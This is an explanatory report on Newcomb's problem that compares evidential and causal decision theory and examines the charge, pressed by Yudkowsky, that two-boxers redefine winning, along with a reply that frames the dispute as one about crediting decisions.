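# Do two-boxers care about winning? Causal decision theory's reply to the charge

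## Newcomb's problem and two ways of calculating expected utility

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the field that studies how a person should choose, given what she wants and believes. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Two rules of choice that agree in most everyday decisions disagree in this case. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational act is one whose performance would be the best news about outcomes. According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational act is one whose expected causal effects are best. People who follow EDT predictably leave Newcomb's problem with more money than people who follow CDT, and critics of CDT have concluded that its followers do not care about winning, or mean something odd by "winning".

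### The boxes and the predictor

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already studied her and forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw one-boxing and left that box empty if it foresaw two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and that nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box.

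| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. So 90% of one-boxers find the million, and 90% of two-boxers find the opaque box empty.

The 90% figure and the transparent box were added later for convenience. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, note that both of Nozick's boxes were opaque and that he spoke only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. They also pass on a warning from the philosopher Isaac Levi about what "right 90% of the time" means. It could mean that 90% of the forecasts of each kind come true, which differs from the usual reading. Suppose the predictor expects 900 of every 1,000 people to one-box. If 90% of its forecasts of each kind come true, 810 of those 900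 people one-box and 90 two-box, while 90 of the other 100 two-box and 10 one-box. Half of the 180 two-boxers then find the million. On the usual reading, which this report adopts, only 10% of two-boxers do.

### Utility, credence and states

Decision theorists describe a choice with a small stock of terms. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent values it. Her credence in a proposition is how confident she is that it is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. A state is a way the world might be that bears on how her act turns out, and an act together with a state yields an outcome. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* illustrates all this with an umbrella. Carrying it has utility 0 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry; leaving it at home has utility −10 in rain and 0 in dry weather. With a credence of 0.3 in rain, the agent multiplies each utility by the credence of its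 state and adds up:

Take the umbrella: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7

Leave it: 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3

The sum is the act's expected utility, and the agent should take the umbrella because −0.7 is the higher figure. This method comes from the statistician L. J. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

An option can have a higher expected payout but a lower expected utility. Someone stranded at night without the dollar for a bus fare may sensibly prefer a sure dollar to a coin flip for $2.02, though the flip is worth a cent more on average. In Newcomb's problem, we assume that each extra dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last, so dollar amounts can stand in for utilities.

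### Dominance

In both columns of the payoff table, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing. If the million is there, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing nothing. One act dominates another when it gives a better outcome in every state, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing. This argument for taking both boxes does not depend on how good the predictor is.

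Dominance reasoning gives bad advice when applied carelessly, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, and concludes that he should not study. His mistake is to treat passing and failing as unaffected by whether he studies, when studying makes passing more likely.

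So dominance reasoning needs a restriction, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is partly about which one. One option is to require that the states be probabilistically independent of the acts, meaning that learning which act the agent performs does not change how likely each state is. This rules out the student's reasoning, but it also rules out the argument for two-boxing, because learning that someone has one-boxed makes it much more likely that the million was there. The other option is to require only that the acts have no influence on the states. This rules out the student's reasoning but allows the argument for two-boxing.

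Nozick had once favored the condition of probabilistic independence. In Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a *Scientific American* column made up mostly of Nozick's comments on readers' letters, he explained why he gave it up. He imagined a man who knows that his father was either S or T. S died young of an inherited disease, and the gene responsible also disposes its carriers to scholarly pursuits. The man would somewhat rather be an academic than a baseball player. But he sees that choosing the academic life would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die of the disease, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice of a career has no effect on who anyone's father was. He took the case to show that dominance can hold even where acts are evidence about states. But he wrote that a clear case does not settle an unclear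 one merely by resembling it, and that anyone who offers the parallel must also explain why Newcomb's problem seems so much harder.

### The evidential calculation

A follower of EDT weighs each state by its probability given the act. Write A for an act, K for a state, and V(A, K) for the value of the outcome that A yields in K. Then:

Evidential expected utility of A = the sum, over all states K, of Pr(K | A) × V(A, K)

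The term Pr(K | A) is a conditional probability, the probability that K and A are both true divided by the probability that A is true. In Newcomb's problem, based on the predictor's record, the probability that the million is there is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing.

One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

These figures are also long-run averages, as the one-boxer explains in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. If she faced the same choice over and over and always one-boxed, she would very probably average close to $900,000 a round, while a habitual two-boxer would average about $101,000.

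EDT favors one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If the predictor is right with probability r whichever choice the agent makes, one-boxing is worth r × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The two are equal at r = 0.5005, a threshold that many readers in Gardner's column worked out.

### The causal calculation

A follower of CDT weighs each state by its unconditional probability, her credence that the state obtains, and uses the same weight for every act:

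Causal expected utility of A = the sum, over all states K, of Pr(K) × V(A, K)

Let p be her credence that the million is in the opaque box.

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is. The calculation therefore agrees with the dominance argument.

The value of p does depend on what the agent expects herself to do. She should think it 90% likely that the million is there if she is sure she will one-box, 10% likely if she is sure she will two-box, and 50% likely if she thinks the two equally likely. The causal figures are then as follows.

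| | Sure she will two-box (p = 0.1) | Undecided (p = 0.5) | Sure she will one-box (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $100,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| Two-boxing | $101,000 | $501,000 | $901,000 |

Both evidential figures appear in this table, in opposite corners. A follower of EDT compares the $900,000 that one-boxing is worth to someone sure to one-box with the $101,000 that two-boxing is worth to someone sure to two-box. A follower of CDT compares acts only within a column, holding fixed the probability of the million.

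It matters to the causal formula, as it does not to the evidential one, how the agent divides the world into states. Nozick and Schmidtz and Wright all point out that one can also describe Newcomb's problem with the states "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong":

| | The predictor is right | The predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

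Neither act dominates in this table. The predictor is right with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does, so Savage's method gives 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 for one-boxing and 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000 for two-boxing. EDT gives the same values, so using unconditional probabilities is not enough to determine the answer. Causal decision theorists therefore also require a state to be a full description of everything relevant that the agent's act cannot causally affect. Whether the million is in the box meets that condition, but whether the predictor is right does not, because the forecast is already made and the agent's choice makes it right or wrong. Under the same rule, the student's passing is not a state, but "he will pass if he studies and fail if he does not" is one, and in that state studying is the better act.

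When an act neither influences the states nor provides evidence about them, Pr(K | A) equals Pr(K) and the two formulas give the same result. Carrying an umbrella is not evidence of rain, so both formulas give −0.7 and −3. The theories differ only when an act is evidence for a state that it does not help cause.

### Where the two theories came from

Savage had assigned probabilities to states alone, so he could not represent a state whose probability varies with the act. The evidential formula, which Richard Jeffrey presented in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), removed this limitation by giving each state a probability for each act. Jeffrey's theory is the standard form of EDT. Four years later, Nozick's essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" set the principle of maximizing expected utility, calculated in Jeffrey's way, against the principle of dominance.

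CDT grew out of attempts to remove that conflict. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of a state given an act with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that state would obtain." Because the agent's choice does not cause the forecast, her credence that the million would be there if she took one box equals p, her credence that it is there, and the same goes for taking both. Maximizing expected utility now favors two-boxing, as dominance does. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, which they circulated in 1976 and published in 1978. They start from the thought that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if he performed each act.

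The formula above, with its unconditional probabilities, comes from Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted in 1988). Lewis objected that the evidential approach commends "an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters beyond the agent's control. Brian Skyrms and Howard Sobel had already proposed their own causal theories, and Lewis thought that all of these theories shared one idea and differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, traces the differences to how much each author assumed about what would happen if the agent acted otherwise. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper assumed that there is always a fact about which outcome each act would bring, but Lewis did not assume this. The difference doesn't affect the calculation in Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the box settle what each act would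 yield.

### The same outcomes and the same values

Followers of both theories maximize expected utility. They list the same four outcomes and put the same value on each. Both formulas use the same function, V(A, K), and differ only in the weights they apply to it. Gibbard and Harper called the evidential quantity *value* and the causal quantity *utility*, and they derived both from a single measure of how desirable each fully described outcome is.

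William Riker, a political scientist who wrote to Gardner's column, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers might just have different appetites for money. Nozick answered that two such people can make the same choices among ordinary gambles, where that difference would show up. They can also agree about the facts. A two-boxer can accept that the million is 90% likely given one-boxing and 10% likely given two-boxing, and a one-boxer can accept that, whatever the box contains, taking both would yield $1,000 more. They can even agree on how much each of them will probably win. Some readers thought that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor, but Nozick told them that the two-boxer believes he will end up with only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes. One-boxers reply with the question "why ain'cha rich?", which has become the name of an argument.

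## The charge that two-boxers have redefined winning

David Lewis, a two-boxer himself, reported the taunt in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that one-boxers have their millions while two-boxers have only their thousands, which one-boxers think shows that two-boxers reasoned badly. In this brief form, the argument proves little. A lottery winner is richer than the neighbor who kept his money, but nobody concludes that buying the ticket was wise. Critics of CDT therefore need a version of the argument in which luck plays no part.

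### From average wealth to irrationality

The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price published such a version in 2012. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets it out in four numbered steps, followed by the principle that Ahmed and Price use to draw their conclusion. In slightly different words, with the principle as a fifth step, it goes like this:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing brings a higher average return than two-boxing.
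2. Everyone can see that step 1 is true.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option.
5. If everyone knows that one way of choosing does better on average than another, it is rational to choose that way. So one-boxing is rational, and CDT is wrong to call it irrational.

The averages in step 1 are the evidential figures of $900,000 and $101,000. Step 2 deals with the lottery winner, who did better than his neighbor although nobody could have known beforehand that he would. Both two-boxers and one-boxers, however, can tell in advance which group will leave richer.

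None of the first four steps mentions rationality. Step 5 moves from average wealth to a conclusion about how to choose, and a causal decision theorist can accept the averages but reject that step.

She may also object to an earlier step, because "does better" can mean two things. Step 1 compares two groups of people, most of whom found different amounts in the opaque box. Step 4 is about a worse option, which suggests a comparison between two acts open to one person facing one pair of boxes. For that person, two-boxing yields $1,000 more. If step 4 means only that two-boxers as a group end up poorer, the causal decision theorist accepts it and rejects step 5. If it means that two-boxing is worse for the person choosing, she denies that it follows from step 3. Weatherson instead rejects the move to rationality because followers of EDT foreseeably do worse than some causal decision theorists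 in other problems.

Ahmed and Price conclude that two-boxers choose irrationally. They do not need to claim that two-boxers also misunderstand what winning is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and the founder of the online forum Less Wrong, makes that further charge.

### Yudkowsky's case

In Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), the predictor is a superintelligence named Omega, which has been right in all 100 observed games. Everyone who took both boxes left with $1,000, and everyone who took only the opaque box left with $1,000,000.

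Yudkowsky's leading principle is that "Rational agents should WIN." Winning means getting whatever the agent values, which need not be money. An agent who cares about other people's happiness wins by making them happy. Yudkowsky calls a method of reasoning a "ritual of cognition" and thinks an agent should keep one only as long as the agent wins by using it. He would give up his own favorite method, the combination of Bayesian probability theory and decision theory, if people using it did systematically worse than people using some alternative because of their decisions alone.

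Yudkowsky would reverse the order in which philosophers usually proceed. They start from an account of reasonable choice and then ask whether reasonable agents get rich. He would start with the agents who leave with the most money, work out what sort of agents they are, and revise his idea of what is reasonable to fit them. The two-boxer objects that one-boxing makes sense only if the choice can affect a box that Omega has already filled. Yudkowsky answers that he doesn't need to believe this, because he can just take the one box.

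The agent's values, by contrast, must stay fixed. Yudkowsky's example is an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee that an agent's utilities must have an upper limit, because otherwise a bookmaker could offer her an endless series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Yudkowsky replies that he values additional life without limit and will not change his values to protect a theory. He writes that doing so would be like deciding to prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000 so that Newcomb's problem no longer counts against one's favorite way of reasoning.

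Yudkowsky then describes two signs that the two-boxer's reasoning has gone wrong, one of which is envy. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, James Joyce imagines a two-boxer named Rachel who admits to a one-boxer named Irene that she wishes she were more like her. Joyce sees nothing inconsistent in this, because on his account Rachel wishes for Irene's options without endorsing her choice. Yudkowsky disagrees. He thinks it makes sense to envy someone's genes if Omega pays people for having them, but Omega pays for one-boxing, and Rachel could have one-boxed. He makes it part of his definition of rationality that a rational agent never envies another person's mere choice, and he thinks an agent who does should make that choice herself.

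The other sign is that a two-boxer can have a strange motive for deliberating. Suppose she could spend another hour thinking and is confident that this would convince her that one-boxing is rational. She would then take one box and find it full. So she has a motive to look for an argument for one-boxing, whereas ordinary deliberation aims to find out which option is best.

Yudkowsky also replaces the money with lives, in case money is too abstract to take seriously. In one version, the reader's daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal. The transparent box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. In another, an asteroid is heading for Earth. The transparent box holds a deflector that works 10% of the time, and the opaque box may hold one that always works. Yudkowsky asks whether the reader would still want to make the "reasonable" choice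 and take both boxes, or would wish with all her power that taking only the opaque box were reasonable.

The structure of the problem survives these changes, as the asteroid case shows:

| | The perfect deflector is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | Earth is certain to survive | Earth is certain to be hit |
| Two-boxing | Earth is certain to survive | Earth has a 10% chance |

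Two-boxing never does worse and sometimes does better, so CDT still recommends it unless the agent is certain that the perfect deflector is there. EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor is right more than about 53% of the time. A causal decision theorist who would take both boxes for $1,000 can say she would do the same here, because she wants Earth to survive and leaving a deflector behind cannot help. The higher stakes make that answer harder to give seriously, but they add no new premise to the argument. Anyone who would two-box for money but one-box for a daughter does have a problem, since the same reasoning applies to both.

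Yudkowsky wrote that a "knockdown criticism" of CDT would take a book or a doctoral thesis, and that he had worked out an alternative theory but not written it up. He later published a theory with Nate Soares. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's review *On Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we should judge whether a pattern of behavior is rational by how good it is for the agent. They apply this even to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, where one-boxers still end up richer. Schwarz thinks two-boxing is the rational choice in that version, because it guarantees an extra $1,000.

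### What the predictor rewards

Two-boxers often say that they lose only because Omega has decided to reward irrational people. Yudkowsky answers by describing predictors that would deserve this complaint. One pays people who were born with a certain gene, whatever they choose. Another pays people who choose the option that comes last alphabetically in English, but only if they choose it for that reason. Omega, by contrast, fills the box for anyone it expects to one-box, however that person reaches the decision. Since Omega excludes no way of reasoning from the reward, Yudkowsky concludes that two-boxers lose only because of what they choose.

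A commenter on the Less Wrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* (2013) turned this into a test of fairness. The commenter thought it would be unfair to inspect an agent's source code and punish it for following CDT while sparing another agent that took both boxes by a different procedure. But the commenter saw nothing unfair ("this is just life") in one procedure earning more than another only because it leads to a different decision.

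Omega rewards the choice it predicts, which may not be the choice the player makes. In Yudkowsky's version this makes no visible difference, because every prediction has come true. If the predictor is right only 90% of the time, the prediction and the choice differ for one player in ten, and those players are paid according to the prediction. Yudkowsky can correctly reply that the predictions track choices closely, but a causal decision theorist will ask whether that is enough to make the money a reward for the choice.

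Yudkowsky illustrates his warning about definitions with the choice of whether to jump off a cliff. People who stay put do much better than people who jump. A defender of jumping could insist that the others had an unfair advantage from the start because they were already set on not jumping, but that supposed advantage is just their disposition to make the better choice. Yudkowsky thinks that two-boxers argue the same way when they attribute the one-boxers' wealth to an advantage they already had. He says that people should be suspicious of their argument if it leads them to name as the winner anyone other than the agent "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". Causal decision theorists will point out that jumping causes the fall, whereas one-boxing does not cause the million to be in the box.

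The philosopher Adam Elga's dialogue *Newcomb University* contains a similar joke at the two-boxers' expense. A visitor named Neutra is touring a campus with Causey, an expert in avoiding electric shocks. One building there has devices that look like ordinary electrical outlets. The devices don't harm children, animals or freshmen, but the experts in shock avoidance stick their fingers in and get shocked. Causey has recently learned that the outlets one floor up are ordinary, and that he had been sticking his fingers into those for no reason.

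### Three accusations

Critics who say that two-boxers don't care about winning may have any of three accusations in mind.

The bluntest version of the charge is that two-boxers do not much want the million, or want something else more, such as the satisfaction of having been reasonable. That is surely true of some people. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined opening the opaque box first and then doing whatever would prove Omega wrong, and thought this might be more fun than having the $1,000. But CDT recommends two-boxing even to someone who cares only about the money.

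A different accusation is that two-boxers want to win but use the word to mean something other than ending up with the most. This is the charge Yudkowsky presses hardest. He complains that causal decision theorists insist that taking both boxes "really wins", even though one-boxers leave with more money. He says that anyone who treats the better choice as an unfair head start has "covertly redefined" winning as obedience to a way of reasoning. The accusation is also the most serious of them, because a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 and says she made the winning choice owes some explanation to a one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000.

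Lastly, critics accuse two-boxers of admitting that they lost and making the excuse that the problem is unfair. Yudkowsky's remarks about genes and alphabetical order address this complaint.

These accusations are hard to reconcile. Someone who is indifferent to the million has no loss to excuse, and neither does someone who has redefined winning so that two-boxers win. Complaining that Omega favors the irrational makes sense for someone who wanted the million and means by "losing" what everyone else does. So a two-boxer's complaint about unfairness is some evidence that he cares about winning in the ordinary sense.

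Yudkowsky is more careful here than some who repeat his slogan, because he separates two groups of two-boxers before he argues against them. Some causal decision theorists believe that two-boxers are doing their best to win and have had the bad luck to meet a predictor who favors other people. Others think that two-boxing is the reasonable choice and that reason, in this case, predictably loses. Yudkowsky compares the second attitude to the idea from *Star Trek* that the impulsive Captain Kirk will always get better results than the logical Mr. Spock. People with this attitude have not redefined winning, because they grant that one-boxers win. They reject the principle that rational agents should win. Yudkowsky advises them to change their idea of what is reasonable.

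He also notes that both sides think an agent should commit to one-boxing if she can do so before Omega examines her. Causal decision theorists think so because the commitment would cause Omega to fill the box. Yudkowsky, whose field was self-modifying AI, inferred that an AI built to two-box would rewrite itself to one-box if it considered in advance that it might face Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists who advise committing plainly want the million. They disagree with him about what to do once the chance to influence Omega has passed.

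### How opinion divides

Yudkowsky's readers mostly side with him. In Less Wrong's 2012 survey, reported in the 2013 post, 726 people chose one-boxing and 78 chose two-boxing. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020 shows that professional philosophers lean towards two-boxing. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks the answers down by field, shows that specialists in decision theory favor it by a wide margin.

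| Group | Number of people | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less Wrong, 2012 | 1,183 | 61.4% | 6.6% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% |

The percentages in the first two rows use different denominators. The Less Wrong percentages include 240 people who gave no answer and 86 who said they did not understand the question. The PhilPapers percentages leave out the 714 philosophers who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. With the same exclusions, the Less Wrong figures would be about 85% for one-boxing and 9% for two-boxing.

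The 2009 PhilPapers survey found a similar pattern within philosophy. Undergraduates split almost evenly, with 18.4% for one box and 16.1% for two, while faculty favored two boxes by 31.4% to 21.3%. Of the 31 decision theorists who took part, 19 favored two boxes and 8 favored one. People who study the problem may come to see the force of the case for two-boxing, or departments may train and select people who already find that case appealing. The Less Wrong result is open to the same doubt. According to the 2013 post, nearly everything the forum had published on decision theory argued for one-boxing or assumed it.

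The 2020 breakdown calls decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" and ranks the fields of philosophy by how much their members would earn in Newcomb's problem, with decision theory last. Only specialists in aesthetics and in Greek and Roman philosophy favored one-boxing, and those groups had just 14 and 17 members. The ranking assumes that earnings are the right standard, which causal decision theorists dispute, so it cannot show that they are mistaken. The PhilPapers surveys also cannot show how many two-boxers have redefined winning, because philosophers reported only which option they favored. Those who think that two-boxing wins gave the same answer as those who think that the rational choice sometimes loses.

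## The reply that the dispute is about credit, not about what winning is

In 2013 a Less Wrong member who used the name PhilosophyStudent asked why so many people on the forum were confident one-boxers. PhilosophyStudent's *Why one-box?* (2013) is a dialogue in which a one-boxer accuses two-boxers of redefining winning, and the narrator answers for them. PhilosophyStudent was drawn to both positions and did not claim to be a two-boxer, but thought it false that two-boxers do not care about winning or that they have a twisted definition of it.

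The defense runs through the dialogue and the comments below it. It can be put as four claims:

1. Winning means ending up with the most utility.
2. One-boxers end up with more than two-boxers, so the one-boxer is the winning agent.
3. We should credit a decision with the winnings that it causes.
4. Two-boxing causes a gain of $1,000 and one-boxing causes none, so two-boxing is the winning decision.

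The first two claims are the critic's own. A two-boxer who accepts them agrees with Yudkowsky that the winner is the agent with the giant heap of utility, so she has not redefined winning. The disagreement starts at the third claim, which is a rule for how much of what an agent ends up with to credit to her decision.

PhilosophyStudent illustrates the rule with blue hair. To decide how much of an agent's money to credit to her blue hair, it is natural to ask what effect the hair had on how much she received. If the hair had no effect, it deserves no credit, even if blue-haired people happen to be rich. The two-boxer likewise credits a decision only with its effect on how much the agent receives.

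### Agent type and decision

The rule gives the two-boxer what she wants only if her decision is a separate thing from whatever the predictor detected. PhilosophyStudent uses "decision" to mean something the agent can make true or false at will, and "agent type" to mean whatever the prediction was based on, such as the state of the agent's brain at the time. The type helps to cause the decision, and with a perfect predictor each is a sure sign of the other, but that doesn't make them the same thing.

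PhilosophyStudent grants that if a decision and the algorithm that makes it were the same thing, CDT would recommend one-boxing, because the decision would then cause the prediction. So the reply depends on separating the two, which some critics deny we can do.

In the comments on *Why one-box?*, pjeby tested the distinction by moving the prediction closer to the choice. If one-boxing is rational when Omega scans the agent's brain at the very moment she decides and fills the box accordingly, pjeby asked, how could it be irrational when the scan comes a fraction of a millisecond earlier? PhilosophyStudent answered that two-boxers care about timing only because it shows what the decision can affect. They will take one box if the decision influences the result of the scan, and both if it does not. A causal decision theorist therefore has to accept that a tiny change in timing can reverse her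 advice about a million dollars. She can reply that the change matters because it determines whether the agent has any influence over the million.

### The accounts

When another commenter asked how anyone could call two-boxing a win, PhilosophyStudent replied with figures. They assume a predictor who is always right.

| | Ends up with | Credit to the agent type | Credit to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
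| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The one-boxing type has the higher total, but the two-boxing decision gets more credit. If the predictor is right only 90% of the time, the totals become averages of $900,000 for one-boxers and $101,000 for two-boxers, but the credit stays at $0 for the decision to one-box and $1,000 for the decision to two-box.

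In the two-boxer's row, the credits add up to $2,000, although she has only $1,000. PhilosophyStudent noted that the accounts would involve some double counting because the effects overlap. The two-boxer's type led her to take both boxes, which got her the $1,000 from the transparent one, so the same $1,000 is credited to both her type and her decision. Nothing overlaps in the one-boxer's row, because the decision gets no credit.

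Double counting of this kind is normal when we credit causes with the difference they make. Suppose a safe holding $1,000 opens only with two keys, held by different people. If either person had stayed at home, the money would still be in the safe. Each can truthfully claim to have made a difference of $1,000, and their claims add up to $2,000. So a critic can't object that the credits don't add up to the total. But the two-boxer can't work out the type's credit by subtracting the decision's credit from the total. In her own case, that would leave the type with no credit, although it is responsible for the whole $1,000.

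### What an act adds in a single state

We can make the decision's credit more exact. The causal contribution of an act in a given state is what the act yields in that state minus what the alternative would have yielded in the same state. Write B for the alternative to A:

Causal contribution of A in K = V(A, K) − V(B, K)

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whether the opaque box is full or empty, which is the premise of the dominance argument. Two-boxing therefore contributes $1,000, and one-boxing contributes −$1,000. The agent can know these figures without knowing whether the box is full or how likely it is to be.

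PhilosophyStudent assigns one-boxing $0, not −$1,000, because he or she compares both acts with a different baseline, taking only the opaque box. Other baselines are possible, such as walking away from both boxes.

| Baseline | One-boxing, million there | Two-boxing, million there | One-boxing, box empty | Two-boxing, box empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other act | −$1,000 | $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
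| Taking only the opaque box | $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Taking both boxes | −$1,000 | $0 | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Walking away | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is ahead in each state on every baseline. Its lead in the top row is $2,000 rather than $1,000 because that row measures each act against the other, so the same $1,000 counts twice, as a gain for two-boxing and a loss for one-boxing.

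The bottom row reveals a gap in the third claim. A one-boxer who finds the million can truthfully say that her decision caused her to receive $1,000,000, since she would have had nothing if she had walked away. A critic could compare this with the $1,000 that a typical two-boxer gained by not walking away, and conclude that one-boxing causes more winnings. But the first figure comes from a state in which the million is there, and the second from a state in which it is not. To block the comparison, the two-boxer has to insist on comparing acts within one state, in addition to crediting a decision with what it causes. CDT imposes the same restriction when it gives the million the same probability whichever act it is evaluating.

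Two comments show how easily people switch between these comparisons. One commenter told PhilosophyStudent that the effect of two-boxing is to get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Another, commenting on *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, wrote that one-boxers take $1,000,000 instead of $1,001,000 and two-boxers take $1,000 instead of nothing. The first compares two people who found different amounts in the opaque box, while the second compares what each person took with what she would have taken by going against the prediction.

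One objection to the second remark is that, with a perfect predictor, nobody ever leaves with $1,001,000 or with nothing. That is correct, but it does not show that the comparison is illegitimate. When we say that a brake failure caused a crash, we compare the crash with a safe arrival that never took place. The critic would have to explain why we can use outcomes that never happen as comparisons in other cases but not in this one.

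### Do two-boxers aim at money or at a difference?

Another commenter on *Why one-box?* argued that Newcomb's problem is about how much money the agent receives, and that two-boxers aren't entitled to maximize a related quantity, "caused gain", instead. This brings back the charge that two-boxers redefine winning, since someone who wanted causal contribution for its own sake would have unusual goals.

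PhilosophyStudent replied that two-boxers are trying to maximize money, and that what caused the money is a further question. The formula for causal contribution supports this, because within a single state the act with the larger contribution always yields more money. A two-boxer who ranks acts by their contributions in a state is therefore ranking them by money in that state. She would much rather have $1,000,000 that her decision did not cause than $1,000 that it did, so she does not value contributions for their own sake.

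In *Two-boxing is irrational*, Noonan (2015) accepts that two-boxing is certain to get the agent more money than one-boxing would, but he still holds that one-boxing is the only rational choice for someone who values each dollar equally. In his view, "getting more than I would if I were to one-box" is not the kind of aim that can justify taking both boxes.

A two-boxer can answer that this was never her aim. Someone who wants to get home early compares two roads and takes the faster one, without having a separate wish to arrive earlier than she otherwise would. In the same way, the two-boxer wants money and compares the acts to find out which will get her more. Noonan could respond that, if money is the aim, one-boxers achieve it. That response assumes that we should judge whether an act serves an aim by how well the people who perform it do, which contradicts the two-boxer's rule of attribution.

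### What "unfair" means

The one-boxer in PhilosophyStudent's dialogue complains that two-boxers have to call Newcomb's problem unfair to explain why they lose, which is absurd in the one-boxer's view. PhilosophyStudent answers that by "unfair" two-boxers mean specifically that the winning agent is not the one who made the winning decision. The agent's total is then a poor guide to which decision was better, because something other than the decision also affects it.

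This can happen only if that other factor differs between the groups. If a coin toss determines whether the million is in the opaque box, the toss affects how rich each player is far more than her decision does, but it affects one-boxers and two-boxers alike. The table compares this case with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 90% of the time.

| | Average in the opaque box | From the transparent box | Average total |
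|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers, coin toss | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Two-boxers, coin toss | $500,000 | $1,000 | $501,000 |
| One-boxers, predictor | $900,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Two-boxers, predictor | $100,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |

With the coin, the average totals differ by $1,000, the amount in the transparent box, so anyone could find the better decision by checking which group is richer. With the predictor, one-boxers average $800,000 more from the opaque box and $1,000 less because they leave the transparent one. They end up $799,000 ahead, which hides the $1,000 disadvantage that comes from their decision.

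Some one-boxers also accept that totals can mislead. One commenter imagined a con man who pretends to be a great predictor but fills the boxes by tossing a coin. He has tried this on billions of planets, and on Earth all his predictions happen to have come true, so one-boxers there are millionaires and two-boxers are not. The commenter would still take both boxes from the con man, but only one from a predictor who used a time machine to see the choice. CDT agrees in both cases, because the choice does not affect the coin but does affect what the time traveler sees. Newcomb's problem lies between the two, because the predictions reliably match the choices, as with the time machine, but, as with the con man, the choice does not cause the prediction.

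Yudkowsky and the commenter who proposed a test of fairness on *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* use "fair" differently. For them, a problem is fair if the reward does not depend on how the agent reaches her decision. The same commenter added that CDT would be the right theory for problems whose payoff depends only on the agent's physical act. In Newcomb's problem, the payoff also depends on the prediction. The problem can therefore be fair in the critics' sense and unfair in PhilosophyStudent's, and both sides can accept this.

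However, the technical sense gives the two-boxer no additional argument. Her claim that the totals are misleading relies on the view that the decision deserves no credit for the million, so someone who thinks it does deserve credit will not find them misleading.

### What the reply concedes

Two-boxers who give this reply accept most of what their critics recommend for the time before the prediction. Yudkowsky noted that they agree an agent should commit herself to one-boxing in advance if she can, and Schwarz calls the point uncontroversial. By committing, Schwarz means what Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne called "binding" in 2004, in which the agent ensures that her future self will take one box automatically, without making a decision.

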